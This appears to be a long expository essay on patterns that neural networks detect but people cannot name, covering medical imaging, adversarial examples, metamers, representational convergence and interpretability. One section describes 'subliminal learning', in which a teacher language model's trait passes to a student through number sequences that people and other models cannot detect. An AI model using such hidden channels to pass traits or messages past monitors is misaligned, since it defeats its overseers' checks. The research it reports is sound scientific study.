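Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, criticised the 2020 measurements for testing about 40 features on one dataset without allowing for chance. With 40 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about two will seem to succeed even if no real difference exists. Their own method kept the search for features separate from the test. It had four stages:

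1. They trained a network on part of a collection of 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.66 on unused photographs from one source and 0.73 on those from another. A copy that trained on randomly shuffled labels did no better than chance.
2. They made heat maps, and also had a program alter photographs to make the network classify them more strongly as male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures similar to vessels, and their optic discs became sharper. From these pictures the researchers wrote down 14 specific hypotheses, such as that men's vessels have more branches.
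3. They measured the 14 features in 100 new photographs. Nine differed between men and women in the expected direction.
4. They measured those nine again in another 400 photographs, this time correcting for the number of tests. Five differences held up.

In men, the retinal vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper outer retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker. Each of these differences can be stated plainly, and anyone can check them with a ruler or a computer.

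The fourth stage was essential. In the first 100 photographs, the number of branches differed between men and women by 1.07 standard deviations, a large effect. In the next 400, the difference was only 0.27, with an average of 351 branches for men and 335 for women. The most reliable single feature, the number of branching points, differed by 0.30 standard deviations. If the numbers follow a bell curve, a person shown one man's eye and one woman's who always chose the eye with more branching points as the man's would be right only about 58% of the time.

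The researchers then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each participant first saw 100 pairs of photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and had to choose the man's. After about 15 minutes of training, they tried another 100 pairs. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6%, no better than chance, to 65.9%. The other group's rose from 52.0% to 66.2%, so experience with retinal photographs gave no advantage.

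An AUC is also a success rate on mixed pairs, so we can compare the participants' scores directly with a network's. After training, the participants did about as well as Delavari and colleagues' network, which had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73. They did much worse than Poplin's network, which had an AUC of 0.97 and had trained on about 540 times as many photographs. It is hard to see how that network could have done so well if there were nothing to find beyond the five features.

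The participants may also have learned cues they could not name, because they read a description of the features but also practised on 50 pairs and saw the right answer each time. Giving one group only the description and another only the practice would separate these effects. Delavari and colleagues also did not intervene on the network's activations, so the study shows that the five differences are real but not that the network used exactly those five.

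The paper compares its result with an older study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a job that supposedly takes years to learn. Once researchers had identified a simple visual feature and explained it to beginners, the beginners quickly matched the professionals. Finding the right feature may often be harder than using it.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) later studied eyes damaged by diabetes in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. They chose 2,967 photographs so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. Two networks identified sex with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The heat maps mostly highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. Delavari and colleagues suggest that diabetes may damage the eye differently in the two sexes, with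 women at more risk of swelling in the macula. This is still a hypothesis, like those they listed in their second stage, and they have not yet tested it by measuring particular features in new photographs.

### Race from X-rays and scans

Radiologists generally believed that they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks could. They used patients' self-reported race and stressed that race is a social category rather than a biological one. They included only Asian, Black and White patients because other groups were too small or the records were inconsistent.

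Neural networks identified patients' race from chest X-rays with AUCs between 0.94 and 0.99, across three collections of images from almost 209,000 patients. When the researchers trained a network on one collection and tested it on another, the AUC for identifying Black patients was still at least 0.96. Networks also recognised race in CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks, with AUCs from 0.78 to 0.96.

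The researchers then tested possible explanations. For some, they predicted race from the suspected cause instead of the image. For others, they removed the cause and checked whether a network could still recognise race.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Predict race from density and age | 0.61 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from diagnoses alone | 0.57 and 0.61 |
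| Different diseases | Use only X-rays with no disease | 0.94 |
| Denser bones | Remove detail from the brightest areas | 0.94 and 0.96 |
| Several of these together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body size | about 0.65 |

None of these accounts for the networks' performance. Disease may still contribute to it, since a network trained on data with an equal mix of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75.

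The researchers then removed information from the images. A low-pass filter removes fine detail and keeps broad areas of light and dark, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on filtered images still recognised race after heavy filtering of either type. Some of the high-pass images looked so empty that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Networks usually did almost as well with a ninth of the picture as with the whole. A network did better than chance even with a 4-by-4-pixel version, which is too small to show recognisable anatomy.

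These results show that information about race is spread throughout the images. They are weaker evidence of what a network relies on when given an intact image, because the researchers trained separate networks on the damaged images. A network trained on 16 grey squares has to use whatever information those squares contain, but one trained on the whole chest image can use something else.

### Cues from equipment and hospital routine

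A network can learn a great deal from a hospital's equipment and habits. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023), a review of bias in medical AI, describes networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 or pneumonia but had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. In the pneumonia study, which John Zech and colleagues published in 2018, about 34% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from another source. A program that ranked the X-rays only by source would have had an AUC of 0.86.

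Gichoya and colleagues knew of this danger. They found that race was still recognisable in images from a single hospital or a single type of machine, and they argued that two of their collections came from places that treated all patients the same way. But patients in one hospital do not all have the same kind of X-ray. Staff may use a portable machine for someone too ill to stand, which makes the picture look different. If one group has portable X-rays more often, a network can use that difference as a clue to race.

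Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether a program could predict race from an X-ray's shades of grey rather than its anatomy. They counted the pixels of each shade and discarded their positions. From these counts, a program predicted race with an AUC of about 0.77. That is well below the networks' performance, but it shows that a fair part of the signal does not depend on the shape of any organ. Shades of grey depend on both the patient's tissues and the machine's settings, so the signal in the counts could come from either or both.

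*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) showed, in two widely used collections of chest X-rays, that the way staff took and processed an image influenced a network's prediction of race. This was partly because these technical factors differed between racial groups in the original data. Correcting for some of these differences, without using any information about race, reduced a known bias in which networks missed disease more often in some groups. Lotter thinks that many factors, not only technical ones, probably contribute to the networks' ability to predict race.

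His result also limits what tests at other hospitals can prove. The networks in Gichoya and colleagues' study worked at other hospitals, which would normally be evidence that they weren't relying on a shortcut. But if many American hospitals have similar differences in how they image Black and White patients, a network can use the same shortcut at all of them.

A network may use such cues even if nobody trains it to recognise race. An MIT article that Everyday AI republished in 2024 describes a study in which the networks that best predicted demographics also had the largest differences in diagnostic accuracy between groups. The researchers suspect that these networks use demographic traits as shortcuts to a diagnosis. The correlation fits that explanation but does not prove it.

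### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

Doctors usually grade the severity of knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from the 1950s and runs from 0 to 4. A radiologist assigns the grade by looking at an X-ray for signs such as bony growths and a narrowed gap between the bones. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than White patients with the same grade, and many doctors have assumed that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress.

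In "An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations" (2021), Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from X-rays how much pain patients reported. The X-rays came from about 4,200 people in an American study of arthritis. Earlier networks had learned to reproduce radiologists' grades, so they could find only what radiologists already looked for.

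Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, while the network's score accounted for 43%. If Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, the difference would be about 9.1 points among patients with the same grade and about 5.7 points among patients with the same network score. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes or less education.

If the score reflects damage in the knee, then the X-rays contain signs of painful damage that the standard grade leaves out. But networks can recognise race in X-rays, so a score might reduce the racial difference by partly tracking race itself. A more diverse training set improved the network's results, possibly because it included more examples of how damage looks in Black patients, but it also gave the network a better chance to learn race. Comparing patients of the same race is the best protection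 against this problem, because race cannot explain why one of them has more pain than another.

The study did not describe what the grade misses, so radiologists know that a useful sign may be there but don't know what to look for.

### Left–right differences in mammograms

Mirai is a neural network that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from a mammogram. Adam Yala and colleagues introduced it in "Toward Robust Mammography-Based Models for Breast Cancer Risk" (2021) and tested it on patients in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. It predicted cancer better than the standard risk calculators, which use facts such as age and family history, but nobody could say which features it used in mammograms that looked normal.

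Jon Donnelly and colleagues suspected Mirai was comparing the two breasts. In "AsymMirai" (2024), they kept Mirai's early layers and replaced the rest with a simple calculation. Their program lines up the left and right breast images, finds the area where the early layers' activations differ most, and uses the size of that difference to estimate the risk. They tested both programs on mammograms from a collection of about 82,000 patients at Emory University.

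AsymMirai predicted cancer within one year with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.84 for Mirai. For cancer within five years, the AUCs were 0.66 and 0.71, respectively. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the left–right difference recovered about 85% of Mirai's advantage over chance at one year and about 76% at five years.

The two programs still rated many patients' risk differently. The correlation between their scores was about 0.7, so AsymMirai's scores accounted for only about half of the variation in Mirai's. A simple program can be almost as accurate as a complicated one without working the same way, because each may identify some high-risk women that the other misses.

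AsymMirai measures the difference between the breasts in Mirai's activations, rather than in features that radiologists have names for. Radiologists have long compared the two sides, but breasts are never exactly alike, and the short instruction "look for a difference between the breasts" does not specify which differences matter. A radiologist could use AsymMirai to find the suspicious area and then look at it herself, but she could not yet make the same estimate without it.

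### From a prediction to a statement

The retina researchers took more of the necessary steps than anyone else. They tested networks on photographs from other places, covered parts of the images, compared men and women who were alike in other ways, and wrote down features and taught them to people.

| Case | Outcome so far |
|---|---|
| Sex from retinal photographs | Several features stated, and people improved after training, but the best networks do much better |
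| Pneumonia from chest X-rays | A shortcut, which hospital the X-ray came from |
| Race from X-rays and scans | Partly technical factors, with the rest unexplained |
| Knee pain | No statement yet of what the standard grade misses |
| Breast cancer risk | A partial statement, which still needs a network to measure the difference |

The open cases need different experiments. For knee pain, researchers could follow Delavari and colleagues' stages, write down what seems to change as the network's score rises, and ask radiologists to grade new X-rays for that change. If those grades predicted pain among patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the network would have led doctors to a sign they had missed. For breast cancer, radiologists could mark the most important left–right difference before seeing AsymMirai's choice, then study the cases where their choice differed from the model's.

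For race, researchers would first need X-rays taken with the same settings and in the same position for every patient. If networks still recognised race in those, it would be worth looking for a bodily difference, though there may be no single one. A network could combine hundreds of faint differences in tissue, posture and health, each of which a doctor would understand but find useless on its own.

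## Experiments comparing what machines and people perceive

The patterns in hospital images come from both the patients and the equipment, so researchers have to guess which ones a network has found. In perception experiments, researchers make the images themselves. They can alter a picture until a network changes its answer, then test whether people respond to the alteration too.

### Adversarial examples

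An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make a network give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes the best-known case. Researchers changed a photograph of a panda in a way that people could not see, and a network then classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

The usual way to find such a change resembles training, except that the procedure adjusts the picture's pixels instead of the model's weights to make the wrong answer more likely. A limit on how much each pixel can change keeps the picture looking the same.

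Tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. If every number changes by 1 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by 30.72. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.55.

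A picture that fools one network often fools others with different designs and training data, and the networks tend to give the same wrong answer. This did not fit the explanation many researchers first gave, that these errors came from noise a network had memorised from its training data.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks rely on patterns that really do predict the right answer but that a small change can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. If the label y is 1 for cats and −1 for ships, f is useful when y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the limit allows:

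average of [ the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

If a measure of furriness averages 0.8 and an invisible change can lower that average by only 0.1, furriness is robust. A faint texture that averages 0.3 is also useful, but if an attacker can lower its average by 0.5 with an invisible change, the average falls to −0.2. The texture then points to the wrong answer, so it is not robust.

To find out whether useful features of the fragile kind exist in ordinary photographs, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

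1. They trained a network in the normal way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and frogs.
2. For each training photograph they picked another class as a target, and altered the picture slightly until the network put it in that class.
3. They relabelled the picture with the target class. A person who looked at the new collection would see, for example, an ordinary cat with the label "dog".
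4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone.
5. They tested the new network on normal photographs with the correct labels.

They chose the targets at random in one version and used a fixed rule in the other, which assigned each class to a different one, so that every cat became a "dog", for example. They repeated both versions with larger photographs from a subset of ImageNet.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs |
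|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is more surprising because everything a person could see in those pictures was misleading. A network that had learned from the visible shapes would classify every normal cat as a dog and get almost nothing right. The new network reached 43.7%, so it must have learned from the alterations, and they must have contained something that also distinguishes real dogs from real cats.

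Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks of five designs on the altered pictures. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from the altered pictures. This fits the idea that adversarial examples carry over between networks because the networks have learned the same fragile patterns.

The experiment gives better evidence than most for three of the four conditions. The new network performs well above chance, its success comes from patterns that people did not notice, and the first network uses those patterns, since altering them changes its answer. It is less clear what the patterns represent. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the patterns could reflect how the collection's makers gathered, shrank or compressed the pictures.

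### Other explanations of the result

Later that year, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected six comments by other researchers. Two of the commentators, both of whom had been sceptical, repeated the experiment successfully.

The alterations might contain faint traces of things people can see. For example, altering a picture of a dog so that a model labels it an aeroplane might make it slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a simple classifier that could use only robust features. After training on the pictures with random targets, it classified 23.5% of normal CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so visible traces explain at least part of that result. With fixed targets, its accuracy was 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded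 that fragile features probably account for most of the accuracy in the fixed version.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even if nobody alters the pictures. He trained a network briefly, until it was right about 63% of the time, and kept only the 18,768 training photographs that it had misclassified, with its wrong labels. A new network trained only on these classified 49.7% of normal photographs correctly. Wallace also used a network that recognised handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels recognised 91% of real digits. In his view, the wrong labels contain information about the network that produced them.

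Ilyas and colleagues accept this and think it supports their view. If a half-trained network has learned that green backgrounds go with frogs, it may label a horse on grass as a frog, and a new network can learn the same association from that mistake. The association helps with normal photographs only because it holds in them. But people can see a green background too, so a network can learn from labels that look absurd without using a pattern that people miss. The version with fixed targets, together with Goh's check, is better evidence of such patterns.

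Some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for alterations that fooled one network while ten others still gave the right answer. These alterations fooled their target 99.3% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary adversarial examples. When Nakkiran relabelled the altered pictures by a fixed rule and trained a new network on them, it classified only 2.8% of normal photographs correctly, because it had learned to match the new labels to the visible shapes, as a person would. An alteration that works on one network may therefore exploit a quirk of that network's weights, and only alterations that also work on other networks are likely to involve a pattern in the photographs.

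Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, examine superposition inside the network as a possible cause of adversarial examples. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions overlap. For example, two neurons could represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart, but activating one feature would lower the readings of the other two. An attacker might combine many small overlaps into a large error. Gorton and Lewis found that reducing superposition in small models made them harder to fool, and that training models to resist attacks reduced superposition.

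This need not conflict with the earlier explanation. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used artificial data in which the researchers chose which features were fragile. Training against attacks made the network drop exactly those features, leaving fewer to pack into the same space. But overlap could make a network easy to fool even if people would recognise all its features. Adversarial examples alone are therefore poor evidence of hidden patterns, and the main evidence for such patterns is the retraining experiment.

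A pattern that helps with one kind of training may be useless for another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, made pictures that contained mainly robust or mainly fragile features and trained networks on them using four methods. One method was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, the network learned without labels by matching two versions of the same picture, filling in missing patches, or removing noise. For each method, they divided the accuracy by the accuracy after training on normal pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for fragile ones. Adversarial examples also carried over well between different network designs trained the same way, but badly between training methods.

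Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts peculiar to one kind of training. That may be too strong, because a faint texture might truly distinguish cats from dogs but help very little when a network has to fill in a missing patch. Their result still shows that the fragile features are less generally useful than the 2019 experiment suggested.

### Discoveries and artefacts

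Buckner argues that the debate needs a third category, artefacts, besides signal and noise. An artefact is a real regularity that comes partly from how someone recorded or processed the data. His simplest example is lens flare, the streaks and discs that a bright light produces in a photograph. The flare helps to predict the light's position and strength, but the streaks and discs were not in the scene itself.

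Artefacts also arise in calculation. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. For a signal that jumps from −1 to 1, the sum is

(4/π) × (sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + …)

Just after the jump, this sum overshoots to about 1.18, and adding more waves narrows the spike but hardly lowers it. The spike shows very accurately where the jump is, but its height is not a measurement of the signal, which never goes above 1.

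Some patterns that people fail to see still deserve attention. Many birds have an additional type of colour receptor, and plumage that looks uniformly dark to us can carry markings we cannot see. Buckner connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the puzzle is why we should expect emeralds to be green after that date. W. V. Quine answered that evolution equipped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this is a practical reason to trust the patterns we find natural, but no reason to reject an unnatural one that predicts just as well. A network may start from different patterns than we do.

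He suggests three ways to tell an artefact from a discovery:

- **Find the cause.** Some image-generating networks used to produce faint checkerboards. Engineers traced these to the step size in one of the networks' operations and could then get rid of them.
- **Try other methods.** If networks with different designs and training methods find the same pattern in the same data, it is less likely to come from any one of them.
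- **Intervene.** Buckner used to get migraines when he cycled through a certain forest in flickering sunlight. The jagged shapes he saw predicted perfectly that he was in the forest, but a pill that removed them would not have changed the trees. If scientists can use a pattern in a protein to make it fold differently, the pattern is probably not an artefact.

Li and colleagues in effect ran the second test, and the fragile features did poorly. But the test can mislead in both directions. Three people with ordinary colour vision would agree that the bird's feathers are plain, and several networks trained on the same photographs could all find the same lens flare. A more direct test would be to photograph new cats and dogs with other cameras and save the pictures in other formats. If a network trained only on altered pictures could still tell the new cats from the new dogs, the pattern would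 be more likely to come from the animals than from how the pictures were taken or saved.

Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on what people want to know. A network that recognises which hospital took an X-ray has learned a real regularity, and it would be the right one for tracing lost images.

### How people respond to altered images

People can sometimes recognize what networks respond to. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used 48 odd patterns that AlexNet had confidently classified as familiar objects. One was a round golden blob classified as a bagel. Two hundred people saw each pattern with two labels, the network's and one from another pattern, and chose which they thought was the network's. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In another experiment, people chose among all 48 labels, and about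 88% of them picked the network's label more often than chance would predict.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that this last figure greatly overstates the agreement. With 48 labels, a person guessing at random will match the network on one picture on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it on two or more pictures, and half of those who matched it on exactly one, as agreeing with the network. A person guessing at random has about a 26% chance of matching it on two or more and about a 37% chance of matching it on exactly one, so this method would count roughly 45% of such people (26 + 18.5) as agreeing. The participants agreed with the network on about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants in the two versions of the experiment agreed with it on a majority.

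Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were matching labels to obvious features, such as the colour of the bagel. They showed people ten of the patterns, each with four labels that all suited its visible features. For a glowing orange curve that the network classified as a volcano, the other choices were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% for people given random alternatives. The network had been over 99% confident with 1,000 labels to choose from. People could evidently see some of what the network used, but not enough to identify its label.

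These patterns look strange to everyone. Ordinary adversarial examples, which look normal, are a harder test. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues reported that such alterations could mislead people who saw a picture only briefly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) then removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In one experiment, they took a photograph that showed neither a cat nor a truck and made two altered versions, one that networks were more likely to label "cat" and one that they were more likely to label "truck". They then asked people which version looked more like a cat. No pixel value changed by more than 16 steps out of 255, and in some pictures the limit was 2.

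People chose the version the networks favoured a few percentage points more often than chance. The bias appeared in all three experiments of this kind, each with nearly 400 participants, and it grew with the size of the alteration. One experiment used a mirror image of the alteration as a control, which adds just as much noise but no longer fits the picture. People still preferred the version with the unmirrored alteration.

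The effect on people is tiny compared with the effect on a network, which may switch to a wrong answer. It still matters for what "cannot articulate" means, because someone may be unable to point to anything cat-like in a picture and yet be slightly more likely to pick that picture when she has to choose. Tacit knowledge normally shows itself this way. At least some of the patterns in these alterations therefore seem to be ones that both people and machines perceive, even though people cannot report them.

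### Pictures that only a network finds alike

Adversarial examples show that networks respond to differences people overlook, but networks also miss differences that are obvious to people. *MAME*, a study of how to search for metamers, describes them as physically different inputs that a system processes as the same. Pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green light are metamers for the human eye. For a unit that adds its two inputs, (1, 3) and (2, 2) are metamers because both give 4.

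In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made metamers for networks that recognise images or sounds. They began with noise and adjusted it until the activations in a chosen layer matched those for a natural picture or recording. The network then treated the two as the same. When the match was in one of the later layers, people often could not recognise the result at all. Changing how the networks were trained made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did.

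This is strong evidence that the networks process images and sounds differently from people, but weak evidence that they have found anything people lack, because a metamer shows what a network ignores. Feather and colleagues also found that other networks tended to have trouble with the same metamers as people. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network rather than necessary for its task.

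### Traits that pass through number sequences

Language models provide a more extreme case of a signal that people cannot find. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, for instance by telling it that it was obsessed with cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. A student model trained only on the numbers it produced sometimes came to favour cats too. Cloud and colleagues had removed anything from the data that might refer to the trait, and neither people nor other models could detect the trait in what was left. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists several models in which researchers have seen the effect, including versions of GPT-4.1, Qwen and Gemma.

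The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and the student had started from different weights. A short calculation suggests why. Let Δ be the change in each weight that gave the teacher its trait, and let g be how strongly each weight affects the output for a given input. If Δ is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about g · Δ. One step of training to copy the teacher then changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of (g · Δ) g. The inner product of this step with Δ is a positive multiple of (g · Δ)², which is never negative. So whatever the input is about, copying the teacher moves the student towards the teacher's weights or leaves it no further away. The argument holds only if g is the same for both models, which it is not if they started from different weights.

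The numbers carry information about the teacher, but this regularity is a feature of one family of models' output, not of cats or of numbers in general. Wallace's new network, by contrast, started from fresh random weights and still learned something true of handwritten digits from his labels. By Buckner's second test, subliminal signals look like artefacts. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that freezes a model's original weights and adjusts a small added set. If that is right, the signal depends on the training method as well as the starting weights.

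In subliminal learning, too, people can explain the mechanism in a few lines of algebra without being able to read the message.

### Whether representations converge

If different networks learn the same representations, those representations are less likely to be artefacts of any one network. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical representation of the world. Huh and colleagues suggested that this happens even between models trained on images and models trained on text.

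Activations from two networks are not directly comparable, because neuron 12 in one does not correspond to neuron 12 in the other. Researchers therefore compare which items have similar activations within each network. Suppose one network's activations for a picture of a wolf are closest to those for a dog, a fox and a coyote, and another's are closest to those for a dog, a fox and a sheep. The networks share two of three neighbours. Averaging this overlap across many pictures gives a local measure of agreement. Global measures compare the similarities between all pairs of items.

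Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that network width and depth can both inflate such scores. Wider layers score higher by chance, and deeper networks offer more chances to find a good match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 have 2,304, so the best pair will score higher even if the networks are no more alike. To correct for this, the researchers repeatedly shuffled which items corresponded and measured how much agreement remained by chance. After the correction, most of the global convergence disappeared, but the agreement about neighbours did not. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes their result as showing that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

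Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that the global convergence can disappear because of how the correction treats the best match across layers, and they consider the question of global convergence open.

Even complete agreement among models would not prove that they had found the structure of the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to that inference because models can also agree on spurious correlations. Many large models learn from much the same internet data, so they may learn the same spurious correlations from it.

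Agreement between networks is also different from agreement with people. Researchers often measure agreement with people using an odd-one-out task, in which people see three objects and pick the one that fits least well. Florian Mahner and colleagues used this task in "Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans" (2025) to find the properties, or dimensions, that best explained the choices of people and of an image classifier. People relied mostly on meaning, such as whether something is an animal or a tool, while the network gave more weight to visual properties such as colour and texture. Closer comparison showed that some of the network's dimensions that had seemed easy to name did not match the human dimensions they resembled.

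Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues found in "Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels" (2025) that image models miss some of the broad categories that people use. People group a lizard with a dog because both are animals, but a model may place the lizard closer to a plant of the same colour and texture. The researchers trained one model to imitate human odd-one-out choices and used it to adjust others. The adjusted models matched human judgments more closely and did better on several standard tasks, including some with unfamiliar kinds of images. On those tasks, the models' difference from people had been a weakness rather than a sign of knowledge that people lack.

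*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes extending the comparison to brain activity. If models and brains both converge on the same representation of the world, the factors that make models more similar to one another, such as size and training on several kinds of data, should also make them more similar to brains.

The most informative items for testing whether machines have concepts that people lack would be those that many separately trained networks group together but people do not. Each such group would need the same checks as the fragile features in photographs, starting with whether networks still form it when the training data and recording equipment change.

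## Examining the internals of trained networks

Experiments on perception show how a network's answers change with its inputs. To learn how the network turns inputs into answers, researchers have to work out what its layers compute. They have done this most completely for the small network that adds numbers as if on a clock face.

### A network that adds by rotating

Neel Nanda and colleagues explained this network in "Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" (2023). It did modular addition, in which counting starts again from zero at a fixed number. On an ordinary clock, 8 + 7 makes 3. They used a clock with 113 hours, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and trained the network on 30% of them. The network quickly memorised these but failed on the others. After thousands more rounds of training, it could do almost all of those too. It must have found some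 regularity, but the regularity wasn't obvious from its weights, which looked like any other tables of numbers.

The researchers discovered that the network places each number on a circle. With 12 numbers, each step around the circle is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. The network records each angle by its cosine and sine, and it can then add two angles with a pair of formulas from school trigonometry:

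cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The cosine and sine are −0.5 and −0.87 for 240 degrees, and −0.87 and −0.5 for 210 degrees. The cosine of the sum is therefore 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the sine is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The resulting angle is 90 degrees, which is three steps of 30 degrees, so the answer is 3.

The network scores each possible answer C by cos(A + B − C), which is 1 if C is right and less otherwise. In the example, 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 score 0.87. With 113 numbers, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, so a small error could make one of them score highest. The network widens the gap by using several circles with steps of different sizes. On a second circle with steps of 150 degrees, 3 still scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other. Nanda and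 colleagues' network used five circles.

A formula with five waves of this kind accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. The network failed when the researchers removed those five waves from the calculation, but it did at least as well as before when they removed everything else.

Hardly anyone would think of adding whole numbers this way, and nobody programmed the network to do it. But the method takes only a few lines to state, and someone with a table of cosines could apply it without the network. Fourier analysis, an existing mathematical tool for breaking a pattern into waves, helped the researchers work out the method. A network that used a less familiar kind of structure might have looked no stranger at first, but the researchers might not have known what to try next.

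An explanation of one network may also be wrong about another that gives the same answers. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, in "The Clock and the Pizza" (2023), trained networks of slightly different designs on modular addition. Some averaged the two points on the circle and computed the sum from the midpoint's position. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. The rotating method is behaviourally faithful to all these networks but explanatorily faithful to only some.

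### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers had no such mathematics for larger networks, so they began by looking at single neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it seems to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition.

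If that is right, the features are still in the layer, but as overlapping directions instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover them. It rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction that the autoencoder learns, and each f is a strength, which is zero or more. Training looks for directions and strengths that make this total as small as possible:

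|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The left-hand part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the copy. The right-hand part penalizes using many features, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is.

The penalty is necessary because many different sums can give the same activation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (1.5, 0.87) is twice the first direction plus the second. It is also three times the first, plus twice the second, plus the third. Both sums are exact, but the strengths add up to 3 in the first sum and 6 in the second, so the first, simpler sum has the lower penalty.

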